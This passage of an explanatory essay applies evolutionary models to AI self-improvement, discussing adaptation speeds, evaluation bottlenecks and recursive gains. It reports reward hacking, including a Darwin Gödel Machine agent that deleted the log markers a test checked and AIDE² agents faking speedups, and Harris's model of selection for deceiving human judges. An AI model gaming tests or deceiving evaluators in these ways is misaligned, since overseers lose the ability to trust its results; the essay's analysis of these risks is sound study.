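If 60% of years are wet but only 40% of a family's seeds suit wet years, the regret is 0.081. A family with the ideal mixture gains about 8% on this one per generation.

Suppose that the climate has just changed, so that 60% of years are wet instead of 40%. One plant in 10,000 already has the new ideal mixture, and the others still have the old one. Lo and Zhao compare three ways of adapting:

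- *Darwinian*: no family changes its mixture, and the better-adapted plants gradually take over.
- *Lamarckian*: in each generation, the other plants also close 10% of the gap between their mixture and the ideal one, and pass the result on.
- *Agent-directed*: before this learning, they create one or more variants, each of which closes a random share of the gap, up to half. An evaluator keeps the closest.

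To reduce regret by 99%, the first population needs about 145 generations, the second 22, and the third, with one variant per generation, 6.2. A rough calculation gives similar figures for the second and third. Near the ideal, regret is proportional to the square of the gap, so the gap has to shrink to a tenth of its size. Learning leaves 90% of the gap each generation, and 0.9²² is about 0.1. A variant closes a quarter of the gap on average, so search and learning together leave 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 of it, and 0.675⁶ is also about 0.1. The Darwinian population is slow mainly because the best-adapted plants are rare at first. They need about 114 generations (ln(10,000)/0.081) just to become as numerous as the rest.

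Learning doesn't always beat selection, however. If *λ* is the share of the gap that learning closes in each generation and Δ is the regret just after the change, Lamarckian adaptation is faster in the long run only if

*λ* > 1 − *e*^(−Δ),

which is 7.8% in the example. Slow learning can even be worse than none, because it makes the families more alike and so weakens selection before the best one has taken over. When learning closed only 1% of the gap, the Lamarckian population needed 223 generations. Agent-directed adaptation is always faster than Lamarckian adaptation in the long run, since it adds search to the same amount of learning. When the condition holds, it is therefore the fastest of the three and Darwinian adaptation the slowest.

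Extra variants help less and less. With two variants per generation, the population needs 4.9 generations; with five, it needs 4.1; and with ten, 3.9. Because a variant can close at most half the gap, even an unlimited number of variants would need at least three generations.

On the easiest problems, a single variant might close the whole gap. The contribution of *n* variants to the rate of adaptation is then proportional to

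1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*.

This sum has no upper limit, but it grows very slowly. Ten thousand variants contribute only about 9.8 times as much as one. Lo and Zhao mention the roughly 10,000 agents that OpenAI ran for about 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Those agents probably gained more than the formula suggests, because they shared their findings and the formula doesn't account for sharing.

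If variants cost money, the cheapest number to try is smaller for harder problems. Suppose each variant costs 5% as much as a round of learning. The cheapest number is then nine when one variant might close the whole gap, five when it can close at most half, and three when it can close at most a fifth. People often try more things when a problem is hard, which makes sense if they care more about speed than cost.

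Lo and Zhao's ranking of speeds depends on the generous assumption that every variant moves in the right direction, whereas in AIDE² only seven of 99 rewrites set a new record. The ranking also doesn't compare AI with people, because a team of engineers who build several prototypes and continue with the best is agent-directed too. And because the plants never get better at learning or searching, the calculation leaves out recursive self-improvement, which might make AI progress accelerate.

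### When the test rewards the wrong thing

A faster search can also make a system reach the wrong goal sooner. Suppose the evaluator in the plant example favours families with 55% of their seeds suited to wet years, although 60% would be best. The plants will approach 55% as fast as they would have approached 60%, and faster still if there are more variants. Their scores will keep rising as they get closer to 55%.

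Ordinary selection can still correct the mistake, because plants at 60% really grow faster. But their advantage over plants at 55% is only about 0.5% per generation, so if they start as one plant in 10,000, they will need about 1,800 generations to become as numerous as the others. The AI equivalent would be a rival system that somebody had built to a better standard. If everyone used the same faulty test, there might be no such rival.

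Lo and Zhao mention a real case from the Darwin Gödel Machine. One test checked whether an agent had claimed to use a tool without using it. An agent got a perfect score by removing the markers in its records that the test relied on.

In AIDE², by contrast, *reward hacking* became less common. Srikanth and colleagues measured how often agents made a routine look faster in a test without a matching gain when it was used to train a model. This happened in 55% of cases with the original agent and 32% with the final one. The grades came from data that the agents had not seen, which probably helped because it left less to gain from exploiting the visible scores. However, Srikanth and colleagues could not identify which rewrites were responsible.

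Harris considers a case where an AI system's fitness is its real ability plus a bonus for misleading the people who judge it. If ability and the bonus evolve independently, and Harris's conditions about locking and limited fitness hold, both will approach their highest possible values. Selection for ability does not remove the deception, because a system gains from both.

This result depends on deception adding to fitness. Suppose an honest system has a fitness of 5, and deception raises it to 7, but people give no computing power to systems they catch deceiving them. If they catch a fraction *c* of deceptive systems, the average fitness of those systems is 7(1 − *c*), which is less than 5 when *c* is above 2/7, or about 29%. For a system with an honest fitness of 20 and the same bonus of 2, the threshold is only about 9%, because getting caught removes more fitness. This is reassuring only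 if more capable systems aren't also much better at avoiding detection.

Harris suggests judging systems by objective tests instead of human opinion. He accepts that systems might still cheat, as the agent that removed the markers did, but thinks there would be less selection for deceiving people in particular. His suggestion works best for tasks with a clear right answer and is harder to apply to AI research, where people often have to judge whether a result is important.

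### What limits the speed

The experiments suggest that proposing changes is often easier than finding out which ones work. In AIDE², testing a rewrite cost much more than writing it. Small improvements are especially hard to confirm. If two agents each solve about half of their tasks and we test each on 60 separate tasks, luck alone will typically make their scores differ by about 9 percentage points. Detecting a real difference of one point with reasonable confidence would take about 20,000 tasks for each agent, and halving the difference would quadruple that number. The amount of testing needed can therefore rise steeply as an agent gets closer to its best possible design and the gains shrink.

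Somebody also has to decide what the test should measure. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions. Mathematical proofs are an easier case. OpenAI's agents spent 88 hours searching for their Navier–Stokes solution and only 17 more putting it into a form that software could verify.

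More computing power lets developers test more variants at once, but it does not always shorten the wait for a result. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), each candidate program needed about five hours on one graphics chip. At that rate, 100 successive generations would take about 500 hours, or three weeks, even with a million chips. If every generation required training a leading model from scratch, which takes months, developers could complete only a few generations a year.

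Speeding up one part of the work soon makes the other parts the bottleneck. AlphaEvolve made one routine in Gemini's training 23% faster, so the routine took about 19% less time. Since this cut total training time by 1%, the routine must have taken up about 5% of the total. Even if AlphaEvolve had reduced the routine's running time to zero, training would have been only about 5% shorter. Similarly, if writing code takes up half of a research project and AI does it ten times faster, the whole project will go only 1.8 times as fast.

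### How much AI speeds up AI research

Weco's experiment had the largest apparent speed-up. In eight days AIDE² produced an agent at least as good, on the four outside benchmarks, as one that people had developed over two years. Two years is about 90 times as long as eight days, but that ratio doesn't measure how much faster AI research has become, because the product that did the rewriting was itself the result of those two years, and the original inner agent was a simplified version of earlier human work. Weco's staff also had to make their product fit customers' systems, and Srikanth and colleagues warn that the evolved agents are complicated and would be harder to deploy. The experiment measures how quickly AI can improve one kind of program when people have already built the tools, the tests and a good starting point.

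Google's 1% figure is a better guide to how much one discovery sped up the training of a real model, but it dates from 2025 and covers only one routine. Forecasters can't infer from either figure how much faster a whole AI company now works.

The most important number in recursive self-improvement is the ratio of each round's gain to the one before. Suppose the first round makes research 10% faster and each later gain is 80% as large as the previous one. The gains of 10%, 8%, 6.4% and so on will never compound to more than about 63%. If each gain is slightly larger than the last, the gains will grow until something else, such as a shortage of chips, stops them. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents became better at improving themselves than the original agent was, but Zhang and colleagues did not show that successive gains grew. The ignition test came closer to measuring this but was too small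 to settle the question. Srikanth and colleagues wrote that a definitive test would be prohibitively expensive.

Evolutionary theory doesn't give this number, because Harris's theorem has no timescale and Lo and Zhao's formulas need measurements of learning and search that nobody has made for AI research as a whole.

The theory is more useful for deciding what to measure. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive includes working agents that scored worse than their parents. With those records, researchers could use the Price equation to separate the improvement due to rewriting from that due to choosing good parents. If most of the improvement came from choosing parents, developers could speed up progress mainly by testing more agents. If most came from rewriting, they would gain more by giving the agents a better language model.
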